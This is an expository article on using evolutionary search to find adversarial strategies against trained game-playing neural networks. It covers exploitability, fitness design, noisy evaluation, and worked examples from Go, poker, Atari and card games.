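# Evolving adversarial strategies against neural-network game players

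## Background: game-playing networks, best responses and evolutionary search

An evolved adversarial strategy is a way of playing a game that an evolutionary algorithm has produced to beat a particular opponent. Here, the opponents are neural networks that already play well. A computer simulates games between many candidate strategies and the network, keeps the strategies that score best, alters them at random and repeats the process. Researchers build such strategies to learn how a trained player fails. Game theory provides a measure of how badly a player can lose, and evolutionary computation is one way to search for the opponent that inflicts that loss.

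A controller is the program that chooses a player's actions. The target controller, which many papers call the victim, is the one under attack. Researchers normally freeze it so it does not learn during the search. The attacker is the strategy, network or program that the search produces.

### How a network plays, and how self-play trains it

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of adjustable weights. To use a network as a controller, a programmer encodes the visible state of the game as the input and reads the output as a preference for each possible action. For example, in the battle stage of Legends of Code and Magic, a small collectible card game built for AI research, each player receives 244 numbers describing the position and chooses one of 145 numbered actions. ByteRL, a network from the company ByteDance, won the game's 2022 competition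 by a large margin. According to *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024), its convolutional layers process the cards, three fully connected layers combine the results, a recurrent layer adds a memory of the battle so far, and a mask rules out illegal actions before the network picks one.

A network can also judge positions. The network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, outputs a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (a forecast of the result), and a tree search uses both to look ahead. This search can make play much stronger. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own AlphaZero for chess. Its policy alone could not beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, while the policy with search beat level 5. The target controller is therefore the network together with its search budget, and a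 result at one budget need not hold at another.

Most of the controllers discussed below learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error to raise the expected reward. In a two-player game, the learner also needs an opponent to train against. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training against copies or past versions of the learner. AlphaZero, for instance, plays a game against itself, and training then moves the value output towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves that the search visited most. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search, gives the advantage of self-play as the learner always facing a player of comparable skill, because the opponent improves along with it. In a variant called fictitious play, the trainer keeps a pool of earlier checkpoints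 and draws each opponent from it at random.

Zhang and colleagues list convergence to suboptimal strategies among the limits of self-play. This can happen because the learner trains only on positions that it and related versions of itself reach, so nothing corrects its play elsewhere. Timbers and colleagues suspected that this gap allowed their attack on a Go network to succeed.

### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

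A win rate is an average over whichever opponents the evaluator chose. The most damaging opponent may not be among them, and if it is, the average understates the damage it does.

One example is ByteRL, a version of which beat a top-ten Hearthstone player from China. Haluška and Schmid froze the Legends of Code and Magic version and trained an attacker network against it. They first trained the attacker to imitate ByteRL's moves, which gave it a 42.4% win rate, and then used reinforcement learning. The attacker then won 90.4% of games drawn from a fixed set of 32 card pools, but only 54.2% with 1,024 pools, so much of its advantage depended on the small number of pools. ByteRL also chose the decks for both sides, so the finding applies only to the battle stage.

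Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated the attack on 32 decks and got almost the same result, 90.1%. Rubin then applied it to a different controller, which searches over possible turns and had scored 50.5% against ByteRL. The attacker reached 61.9%. The two controllers were nearly even in direct play but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The head-to-head and attack runs used somewhat different search settings, so the comparison is approximate, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

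Poker provides clearer evidence because the worst case can be computed exactly. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed it for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. These programs used precomputed strategies, not neural networks. Hyperborean.IRO nearly tied with the top-ranked Rockhopper, losing by 3 thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger forced bet), with a margin of error of 2. Against a perfect adversary, however, Hyperborean.IRO would lose 135 thousandths per game and Rockhopper 300. A third program, PULPO, also nearly tied with Rockhopper but would lose 399 against a perfect adversary. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

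Ratings have the same problem, and it is worse in games with cycles. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained several controllers for competitive Pokémon battles. With a single team, fictitious play from scratch beat fictitious play that had started from imitation of human players, by 83 games to 17. The imitation-started controller beat one trained by another population method, double oracle, also by 83 to 17. But double oracle beat fictitious play from scratch by 62 to 38, so no single ranking can represent all three results. *VGC-Bench* then trained an exploiter against the highest-rated controller for each of four team-set sizes, and after three million training steps each exploiter won about 100% of its games. Similarly, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained exploiter for the fighting game Street Fighter ended up winning more than half its games against every baseline.

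Self-play does not always leave a controller so easy to exploit. In the bluffing game Liar's Poker, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained exploiters earned about 1.0 points a round against an early checkpoint of the network Solly and steadily less against later ones. Solly therefore improved against this kind of exploiter, though a stronger one might have found more to exploit. The attackers in all these learning experiments were trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved, so the results show that the weaknesses exist but not how well evolution finds them.

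### Best response and exploitability

Game theory makes "the worst opponent" precise. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let σ be the target controller's strategy, τ a strategy for the attacker, and u(τ, σ) the attacker's average score when the two meet. The best response to σ is the τ that makes u(τ, σ) as large as possible. Let v be the value of the game to the attacker, meaning the average score the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

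exploitability(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − v

where the maximum runs over every strategy τ open to the attacker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) puts the same formula into words as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. A strategy with zero exploitability belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An attacker who always plays paper beats rock half the time, ties a quarter of the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, which averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. No mix of the three can average more than the best one,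 so always playing paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

The same player breaks even against an opponent who picks all three options equally often, however many games they play. It earns 0.25 points a game from anyone who always plays scissors, so it would rank highly in a tournament full of scissors players. Only playing paper exposes its fault. The equal mixture is the equilibrium strategy, which makes it sound play, but it can't exploit an opponent's faults. As Timbers and colleagues point out, it only ties a player who always chooses rock.

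Where the two seats are unequal, as in poker, researchers usually compute the best response from each seat and average the two results. The two game values, which are unknown in large games, then cancel. Many experimental papers report the attacker's win rate instead. In a symmetric game without draws, a 90% win rate converts to 0.8 points per game above the game value.

In games such as chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. If the target always makes the same move in the same position and some line of play beats it, the best response wins every time, and the target's exploitability is as high as it can be. A strong program with one obscure weakness then scores the same as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs as well as how much it wins.

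### Why a search gives only a lower bound

The ordinary method of computing the maximum exactly visits every state of the game. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take about ten years to visit at three billion a second. Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation to 76 processor-days by grouping situations that look alike to an outside observer and using other regularities of poker. Exact calculation is infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has some 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

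Researchers therefore freeze the target and search for a strategy that exploits it. With the target fixed, its replies are part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a single-player problem whose optimal solution is the best response. The search may return a strategy τ that is worse than the best response, so τ's score is only a lower bound on the maximum. If τ gains 0.2 points a game over the game's value, the target's exploitability is at least 0.2 and could be much higher. Failing to find an exploit does not show that the target is safe.

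The bound can be loose, as shown by a simplified version of two-player hold'em for which the exact answer is known. In this game, a player who always calls loses 2.33 big blinds to a perfect adversary, summed over both seats. The learned attacker of Timbers and colleagues won 1.61 of that, or 69%, while a probe built on poker-specific rules won nearly all of it. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker did better, winning 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds, compared with 5.69 for the probe.

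The starting point of the search matters too. In the card-game experiments with 1,024 pools, Haluška and Schmid got their 54.2% win rate only from attackers that had first imitated ByteRL. Attackers that started from random weights averaged 41.8%, so random starts alone would have produced no winning attacker. In chess, Timbers and colleagues beat an AlphaZero checkpoint taken after 50,000 training batches but none taken after 100,000 or more. They attributed the failures to a lack of learning signal, because an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from.

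A measured score also has sampling error, which Rubin estimates at about plus or minus three percentage points over 1,000 games, so even the lower bound must be measured over enough games to be reliable.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary algorithms are one family of methods for this search, and the genetic algorithm is the textbook example. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, illustrate it with a search for 111 among strings of three binary digits.

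The algorithm begins with a population of random candidates, say 010, 101 and 000. Each string is a genome, the encoded form of a candidate. Fitness is the score that decides which candidates reproduce. Here it is the number of ones, so the three score 1, 2 and 0. Selection then picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates. If the chance of selection is proportional to fitness, each draw picks 101 with probability 2/3, 010 with probability 1/3 and 000 with probability 0. Crossover combines two parents. For example, cutting 010 and 101 after the first digit and swapping the tails produces the children 001 and 110. Mutation then changes occasional digits at random, and may turn 110 into 111. The children form the next generation, and the process repeats until a candidate reaches the goal or time runs out.

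Mutation was necessary in this example because crossing 010 and 101 at a single cut cannot produce 111. Mutation also keeps the population varied, whereas selection reduces variety, and much of the skill in designing an evolutionary search lies in balancing the two. A common alternative to proportional selection is the tournament, in which a few randomly drawn candidates compete and the fittest becomes a parent. Larger tournaments give weak candidates less chance of being selected. Many designers also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that an unlucky mutation cannot lose it.

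A genetic algorithm can attack a game controller by evolving a list of moves, a set of rules or the weights of a network instead of a binary string, and by scoring each candidate on its results against the frozen target instead of its count of ones. Robert Axelrod's 1987 work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, was an early use of a similar method. Vié and colleagues recount that his genetic algorithm found strategies that exploited weaknesses in a sample of fixed opponents and so outscored tit for tat, the well-known rule of copying the other player's last move. Those opponents were simple programs, not neural networks.

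### Neuroevolution and quality-diversity search

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to produce neural networks, searching over their connection weights, their structure or both. In the simplest scheme, the designer fixes the structure, and the genome is a list of all the weights. Risi and Togelius (2014), in *Neuroevolution in Games*, describe the rest of the procedure, which is the loop above: decode each genome into a network, let the network play for a while, record its score, breed from the better ones, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of generations. The main drawback they name is that a person cannot easily work out what an evolved network does by looking at it, which matters when the purpose of an attack is to understand a weakness.

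Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in kind, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to settle on one good solution or a few similar ones. The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user first chooses some features of behaviour and divides their range into a grid of cells. For chess programs, one of Mouret and Clune's examples, the features might be aggressiveness and speed of play, with win percentage as the fitness. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, mutates it (or crosses it with another), and tests the result to measure its fitness and behaviour. It stores the new solution in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution, and otherwise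 discards it.

Against a frozen target, such a grid would hold the best attacker found for each style of play. An empty or low-scoring cell could mean that the style is impossible, that it is harmless to the target, or that the search missed a good solution. The random changes are also not guided toward better solutions, and *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) notes that this can slow progress when the genome is long, as it is for a large network.

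### Hillis's parasites and the first evolved players

The idea of evolving tests along with the thing they test goes back at least to *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons and swaps that put a list in order and are unrelated to neural networks. The goal was to sort 16 items with as few comparisons as possible. The best human design used 60. Evolution with randomly sampled test lists got no lower than 65, partly because after a few generations almost every surviving network passed almost every test.

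Hillis then added a second population, of parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its fitness was the number of those lists that the sorting network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Parasites that exploited a common flaw therefore multiplied, so a flawed design became a target once it spread through the population. The best network from these runs used 61 comparisons. Hillis wanted better sorting networks, and both populations kept evolving, which is called coevolution. An attack on a frozen controller evolves only the attacker, but its fitness function, like the parasites', rewards the opponent's failures.

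Neuroevolution was first used in games to make good players. Risi and Togelius describe Blondie24, an evolved network that reached human master level at checkers; evolved evaluators for Othello; and NERO, a video game in which people evolve teams of robots and send them into battle. For board games, fitness was usually the win rate against one or more opponents. The same method becomes an attack when the target is the only opponent and the result need not play well against anyone else.

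### Why evolution suits the task

An evolutionary attack only needs to play games against the target and read off a score. It does not use the target's weights, training data or internal calculations, so it can work against a program that can be reached only through its moves. It also does not need gradients, the slopes that most neural-network training uses to decide which way to adjust each weight. Game rules with discrete moves and sudden endings do not provide these slopes, and Vié and colleagues list not requiring differentiability as one of the main advantages of genetic algorithms.

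Reinforcement learning can also treat the target as a closed box, and Haluška and Schmid chose to use only techniques that do. Evolution allows more kinds of attacker. Policy-gradient methods such as the one they used must compute gradients through the attacker's own network, while evolution can work on anything it can copy, alter and score, including a list of moves or a short program that a person can read.

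Evolutionary search requires a large number of games. A population of 100 candidates, each playing 100 games a generation for 1,000 generations, plays ten million games, and each game includes the time the target takes to choose its moves. Evolution can also run into the problem that stopped the attack on AlphaZero in chess. If every candidate loses every game and the score records only wins and losses, all candidates have the same fitness, and selection cannot favor any of them.

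## Defining the attack and scoring the attackers

Before running a search, a researcher decides what the attacker may change, what information about the target it may use, and how to score it. These choices determine what a win shows about the target. An attacker that wins by feeding the target false images exposes a different fault from one that wins with legal moves, and some attackers score well without exposing any fault.

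### What the attacker may change

In the simplest kind of attack, the attacker plays the target as an ordinary opponent, using only legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the Go program KataGo this way in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained their attackers with reinforcement learning, not evolution, and the attackers could only place stones or pass.

The attacker may instead choose the starting position, which should be one that could arise in a real game. Wang and colleagues fault an attack by Lan and colleagues (2022) on this point. That attack added two moves to a Go board, but KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered record made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move itself. They add that an attacker who could force a move could simply make the opponent resign.

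The attacker may also give the target false observations while leaving the game itself unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) adds the target's actions, the state of the game and the rules by which the state changes to what an attacker could tamper with. An attacker can change an observation or an action just by editing numbers as they enter or leave the network, but has to modify the simulator to change the state or the rules.

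### The minimalistic attacks of 2019

An early evolutionary attack on game-playing networks altered the screen images they received as input. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to find how few pixels they had to change to make a network play badly. They attacked networks trained with four reinforcement-learning methods on six Atari games. Each network received the last four screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels.

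The genome listed the pixels to alter, with two coordinates and a change in brightness for each, so an attack on four pixels was a list of 12 numbers. To define the fitness, let o be the action the network prefers on the true image, and let p(j) be the probability it gives to action j on the altered image. Then

fitness = max p(j) − p(o)

where the maximum runs over every action j other than o. Suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "stay" 0.1. With no alteration the fitness is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If a changed pixel shifts the probabilities to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, the fitness is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.1. A positive score guarantees that a network which always takes its most probable action now takes a different one.

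For each frame under attack, the algorithm kept a population of 10, carried over the best two, and filled the other places by crossover and mutation. It stopped at the first positive score or after 400 evaluations. Each evaluation was one query to the network, which takes far less computation than a whole game. Qu and colleagues attacked only frames in which the network strongly preferred one action. In Pong, those were the frames with the ball close to the paddle.

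Changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of the image, cut the score in Breakout by more than half for all four training methods. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut one network's score from 10,000 points to 0. That network was trained with DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The DQN network for Breakout fell from 224 points to 13.7 when the attack changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535.

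These networks were therefore very sensitive to their input, but the results don't show that an opponent could beat them. Breakout has no opponent, and a player in a two-player game usually can't edit the other player's screen. The fitness function also measured only whether the action changed. Qu and colleagues assumed that changing the action would lower the score, and the falling scores supported this assumption.

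### What the attacker may know

At a minimum, an attacker learns the outcome of each game. In the black-box setting of *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the attacker observes the state of the game and whether the target succeeded, but does not know the target's structure, weights or training rewards. The attacker in *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) is more restricted, observing only part of the game and knowing little about the opposing team beyond its size. Both studies trained attackers by reinforcement learning against neural networks.

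An attacker with more access can query the target. Wang and colleagues let their attacker submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but not the weights, and called this grey-box access. Qu and colleagues gave their algorithm much the same access but called it black-box, so readers can't rely on the labels to tell what an attacker could read.

An attacker's win rate can depend heavily on how it queries its victim. One of the KataGo attackers looked ahead by predicting KataGo's replies. Against KataGo with a very small search, it won 88% of games when it predicted replies by reproducing that search exactly, and 15% when it used only the network's raw move probabilities.

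An attacker with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how each input number affects the target's decision. An attacker without them can train a substitute network to imitate the target and compute gradients on that instead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does this for attacks on observations, using only the target's observations and actions. However, the substitute may differ from the target in ways that weaken the attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why such attacks transfer poorly: the false inputs don't match how the target makes decisions, and they overfit the substitute.

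An attacker can be allowed different information during the search than during a game. In a card game, it could reasonably query the target a million times during the search. But if it can also see the target's hand during a game, it may win without finding any flaw in the target's play.

### Fitness functions and false successes

Win rate is the most direct fitness function, but it does not distinguish an attacker that exploits its target from one that is simply a stronger player. To rule out the second possibility, Wang and colleagues measured the computation their attackers used, which was less than 14% of KataGo's own training, and looked for a cycle of results. Their attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but amateurs beat the attackers, which would not happen if the attackers were stronger players than KataGo.

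A candidate can also win by exploiting the scoring rules. The first KataGo attacker won 99.9% of games against the network playing without search by getting it to pass too early, then passing as well to end the game. Under the computer scoring rules used, the attacker's small corner counted, but a much larger area of KataGo's did not, because it still contained some of the attacker's stones. KataGo had trained under those rules, so this was a real failure, but it is weak evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight on the board. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and repeated the attack. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the defended network without search by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The first search had stopped at a high win rate before finding this more interesting weakness.

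**Score margin** lets the search rank candidates even when they all lose, since losing by 5 points is better than losing by 50. But it can favour candidates that never win. Suppose one candidate wins 90% of its games by 1 point and loses the rest by 50. Its average margin is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. A candidate that loses every game by 2 points averages −2 and ranks higher. Wang and colleagues recorded the margin but did not train on it. To keep the attacker from losing every early game, they trained it first against weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

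**Shaped rewards** add credit during the game for things that the designer expects to lead to a win. A candidate can collect the credit and leave the target unharmed. Zheng and colleagues gave their attackers a bonus for exploration, for example for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the total was

total = harm to the target + τ × exploration bonus

where τ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus helped the attackers find weaknesses. In a simulated contest where the attacker tries to block a runner, they reached a success rate of 83.91%. Late in training, however, the bonus could distract them from harming the target in tasks that gave a reward only for success. Zheng and colleagues responded by adjusting τ during training. A simpler precaution is to record the plain win rate as well and use it to choose the final attacker.

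In a zero-sum game, **harm to the target** is equivalent to winning. In other games, a candidate may ruin both sides' results or create an obstacle that would stop any player. Putting a different controller in the target's place helps to show whether the target itself is weak. If the replacement does just as badly, the search has probably just found a hard situation. Regret, which compares the target's result with the best possible result, provides a similar check.

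### A private reward: the neutral-agent attack of 2025

Measuring harm is harder when the target's reward is private. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the attackers are bystanders. In their StarCraft II battles, a neural-network team fights the game's built-in opponent while the attackers control neutral units on the same map. The neutral units may not attack the team or take part in its task, so they can influence it only through the shared surroundings. The attackers learned with QMIX, a reinforcement-learning method for teams.

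Peng and colleagues used observable signs of failure, which they call failure paths, instead of the target's reward. The two general paths are damage to the target and delay to its task, and the designer sets a weight for each. For driving, examples include collisions and late arrival. As with any shaped reward, an attacker can earn direct credit for damage without achieving its goal, because a team can take damage and still win.

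The preferred version therefore starts from the final result. The attackers receive a large reward if the target fails its task and nothing if it succeeds. Because one reward at the end gives little guidance about individual moves, a second network with a memory estimates a reward for each step from the attackers' partial view. Training adjusts this network so that its estimates over a game add up to the final reward:

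error = (final reward − sum of estimated rewards)²

On four StarCraft maps, the target's win rate fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. It fell from 100% to 12% in a simulated highway task and from 72% to 28% at a simulated intersection. Retraining the target team against fixed attackers raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

An evolutionary version of this attack could probably do without the second network, since evolution scores whole games and can use the final failure directly. Peng and colleagues note that making one member of a cooperating team act at random can greatly raise the team's failure rate, so disruption alone may account for some losses. The evolved units would therefore need to be compared with neutral units that move at random.

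### How noise picks the winner

Even a well-chosen fitness function gives a noisy score when it averages only a few games. If a candidate's true win rate is p, its measured rate over n independent games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

Now suppose a population contains 100 candidates and every one has a true win rate of 50%. Their scores will scatter around 50%, and the highest will lie about 2.5 standard errors above it, at roughly 78%. The search will report a strong attacker where there is none. More games shrink the error, but only with the square root of their number:

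| Games per candidate | Standard error | Typical best score of 100 candidates at 50% | Games over 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 78% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 63% | 500,000 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 56% | 2,000,000 |

Keeping the best score of the whole run overstates the attacker's strength even more. Fifty generations of 100 candidates produce 5,000 scores. If every candidate's true win rate is still 50%, the luckiest will win about 18 of its 20 games.

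Real candidates differ in strength, so part of a high score is usually deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true win rates and e the standard error of each score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best-scoring candidate of K is overstated on average by

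κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for K = 100. Take s = 5 points. With 20 games each, the top candidate appears to be about 31 points better than the average candidate but is really only about 5 points better. With 400 games, it appears 14 points better and is really 11 points better. The truly best candidate would be about 12.5 points above average, so the longer test finds nearly the best one, and the shorter test mostly rewards luck.

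Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, not game players, but the selection step is the same. When the models kept changes that scored better on 16 test items, their final scores on those items exceeded their accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

### Remedies and their cost

The essential remedy is to retest the winner on games that were not used to choose it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers evaluate Atari players, makes the same recommendation because the best score during training is a biased estimate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, re-scoring on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

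Using the same random seeds for every candidate in a generation makes comparisons between them fairer. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random-number generator, and it determines the cards, maps or other chance events. If every candidate plays the same 20 deals, none ranks higher just because it drew easier ones. If two candidates' scores over 20 games are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 16 points. If sharing deals gives the scores a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 11. All the candidates may still look too good if the shared deals happen to be easy, so the retest needs new seeds.

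The third remedy is to play more games with the best candidates. For example, after a search of 100,000 games, the ten best candidates could play 400 fresh games each. The top score among those ten will again be partly luck, so that candidate could then play another 1,000 games, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and a basis for a confidence interval. The two extra stages add only 5,000 games. If a game contains 50 target moves and the target thinks for one second on each, the 100,000 games of the search take 58 days on a single machine.

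It is less clear how much to re-test during the search. *Bandit-Based Random Mutation Hill-Climbing* (2016) repeatedly re-scores the best genome so far and compares new candidates with that genome's running average. This helped with long genomes but not short ones. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that on one noisy test problem, averaging more evaluations first cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial, then makes it exponential again. They also constructed a problem on which a fixed number of evaluations fails but a varying number works.

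Keeping old scores can even work better than re-scoring. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed an algorithm that keeps one parent and replaces it whenever a mutated child scores at least as well. The task was to maximise the number of ones at the start of a binary string, and the noise sometimes flipped bits before scoring. The algorithm can tolerate a constant noise rate if it keeps the parent's first score, but only a rate that shrinks rapidly with string length if it re-scores the parent at every comparison. A parent's lucky score does not block progress for long, because mutation soon produces a child whose true score is as high, whereas constant re-scoring keeps introducing new errors.

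Even with this proof, researchers still need to do a final retest before reporting a win rate. The proof concerns how quickly a search reaches the best solution, not whether the score it stores is accurate, and game results can be much noisier than an occasional flipped bit. Ignoring noise may help the search while it runs, but it can make the reported win rate inaccurate.

### Memorising one game

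If the attacker is a fixed list of moves, the simulator always starts from the same seed, and the target always chooses its most probable move, every game is identical. Twenty games then provide no more information than one, the win rate is either 0% or 100%, and the standard-error formula no longer applies. By changing one move at a time and testing how far each new list gets, evolution can gradually produce a winning list for that one game, but the list may fail if even one card changes.

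Atari games show how large this effect can be. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that cartridges had a fixed seed, but many games kept drawing random numbers during the title screen, so each game depended on when a human pressed start. In the standard research emulator, every game began from the same state. Their evolved players had learned to memorise and did much worse under several mild forms of randomness. Players evolved with some randomness scored lower in the fixed games but held up better when conditions varied.

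*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tested the Brute, an algorithm that records action sequences and follows the best one found so far. The study then introduced "sticky actions", which give each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, which reacts to the screen, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

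Random starting positions alone are not enough, because the game is deterministic afterwards and methods like the Brute still do well. *First return, then explore* (2020) therefore evaluated its exploration algorithm with both sticky actions and random idle moves at the start. In a card or board game, the researcher can vary the deals and opening moves instead. Making the target choose its moves at random is more questionable, because it turns the target into a different controller.

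The usual check is to evolve on one set of seeds and test on another. Changing the seeds every generation, while giving all attackers in a generation the same ones, also makes memorising harder, but it may not improve the results. Hu and Tang redrew the test items each generation in one setting and saw no improvement in the final gain. A few dozen seeds can also be too few, as with the attack on ByteRL, which lost most of its advantage when the card pools increased from 32 to 1,024.

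If the real target is deterministic and always starts from the same position, a memorised win is a genuine exploit that will work every time. But it identifies only one losing game, and the researcher has to vary that game to learn whether the target has a more general weakness.

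## Evolving strategies written as move lists, rules or programs

An attacker can be a list of moves, a table, a set of rules or a program instead of a neural network. The encoding then determines which strategies the search can find and how easily a person can read the winning one. A richer encoding covers more strategies, but it enlarges the search space and makes a random change more likely to produce something that does not work at all.

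### Move lists, and one generation by hand

The genome can be a fixed list of moves, which the attacker plays in order whatever the target does. Mutation replaces one move with another, and crossover joins the start of one list to the end of another. Both always produce a usable list, provided the game has a rule for illegal moves.

Suppose a runner must avoid a pursuer for eight turns on a five-by-five board. The runner starts in column 3, row 4, and the pursuer in column 3, row 1. Each turn the runner moves one square left (L), right (R), up (U) or down (D), and then the pursuer moves one square. A runner who moves into the edge of the board stays put. The pursuer wins if the two ever share a square.

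The pursuer is the frozen target. It is a neural network, but suppose that on this board its play comes down to one habit. If the runner is in a different column, it steps sideways towards that column, and otherwise it steps up or down towards the runner. The attacker's fitness is the number of full turns the runner survives. Here is a random first population of six:

| Candidate | Moves | Turn of capture | Fitness |
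|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R L L R D U D L | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | D U D R L R L R | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | U U L D L D R D | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | L L L U R D U R | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | D D R L U L R U | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | R R R U D L R L | 5 | 4 |

Candidate 1 begins with four sideways moves, and the pursuer follows each one, so the gap stays at three rows. When the runner moves down on turn 5, the gap shrinks to one row because both players move toward each other. Moving up on turn 6 keeps the gap at one row, and moving down on turn 7 puts the runner on the pursuer's square.

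The algorithm copies the two best candidates, 1 and 4, into the next generation unchanged. It fills the other four places with the children of two pairs of parents. Each parent is the fitter of two candidates drawn at random, so the weakest candidate can never be a parent. Suppose the draws are 1 and 5, 3 and 2, 4 and 3, and 6 and 2. The pairs are then 1 with 3, and 4 with 6. The algorithm picks a random point to cut each pair, here after the fourth move for the first pair and after the third for the second.

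Each move in a child then has a one-in-eight chance of mutating into one of the other three moves. On average, one move per child changes, and the probability that none do is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%.

| Parents (start + end) | After crossover | Fitness before mutation | Mutation | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | R L L R L D R D | 7 | move 8, D to L | 8 |
| 3 + 1 | U U L D D U D L | 3 | none | 3 |
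| 4 + 6 | L L L U D L R L | 4 | move 1, L to U | 4 |
| 6 + 4 | R R R U R D U R | 5 | move 2, R to D | 4 |

The average fitness rises from 3.5 to 5, and one child survives all eight turns. Half of that child came from candidate 3, which had lost on turn 4 without playing its last four moves. Candidate 3's fitness therefore did not reflect the quality of those moves, which were first tested after crossover. Mutation fixed the last error in one child and made another child worse.

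There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 lists of eight moves, so a computer could try them all. With 50 moves there are about 10³⁰ lists, which is too many to try, so the search has to be guided.

The winning list, R L L R L D R L, exploits a real flaw in the pursuer, which never gets closer while the runner keeps changing column. But a reader has to infer this from the moves, and one of them, the D on turn 6, is a mistake that gave away two rows. The list also fails if both players start in column 1, because the third move runs into the edge and the runner loses on turn 6. A much better attack is the rule "at the left edge step right, otherwise step left", which works from any column and for any number of turns. A fixed list cannot express this rule because its moves don't depend on where the runner is.

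### Tables and scoring formulas

A table of action probabilities lets the attacker respond to its situation. Each row lists the probability of taking each action in one state. In the pursuit game, the states could be the runner's five possible columns. The table would then hold 20 numbers, and putting probability 1 on R in the first state and on L in the other four reproduces the rule above.

Mutation changes a number, and the program then rescales the row to add up to 1. Crossover takes some rows from each parent. A person can read a small table easily, but its designer has to choose the states in advance. If the target's flaw depends on something the states leave out, such as the pursuer's previous move, no setting of the table can exploit it reliably.

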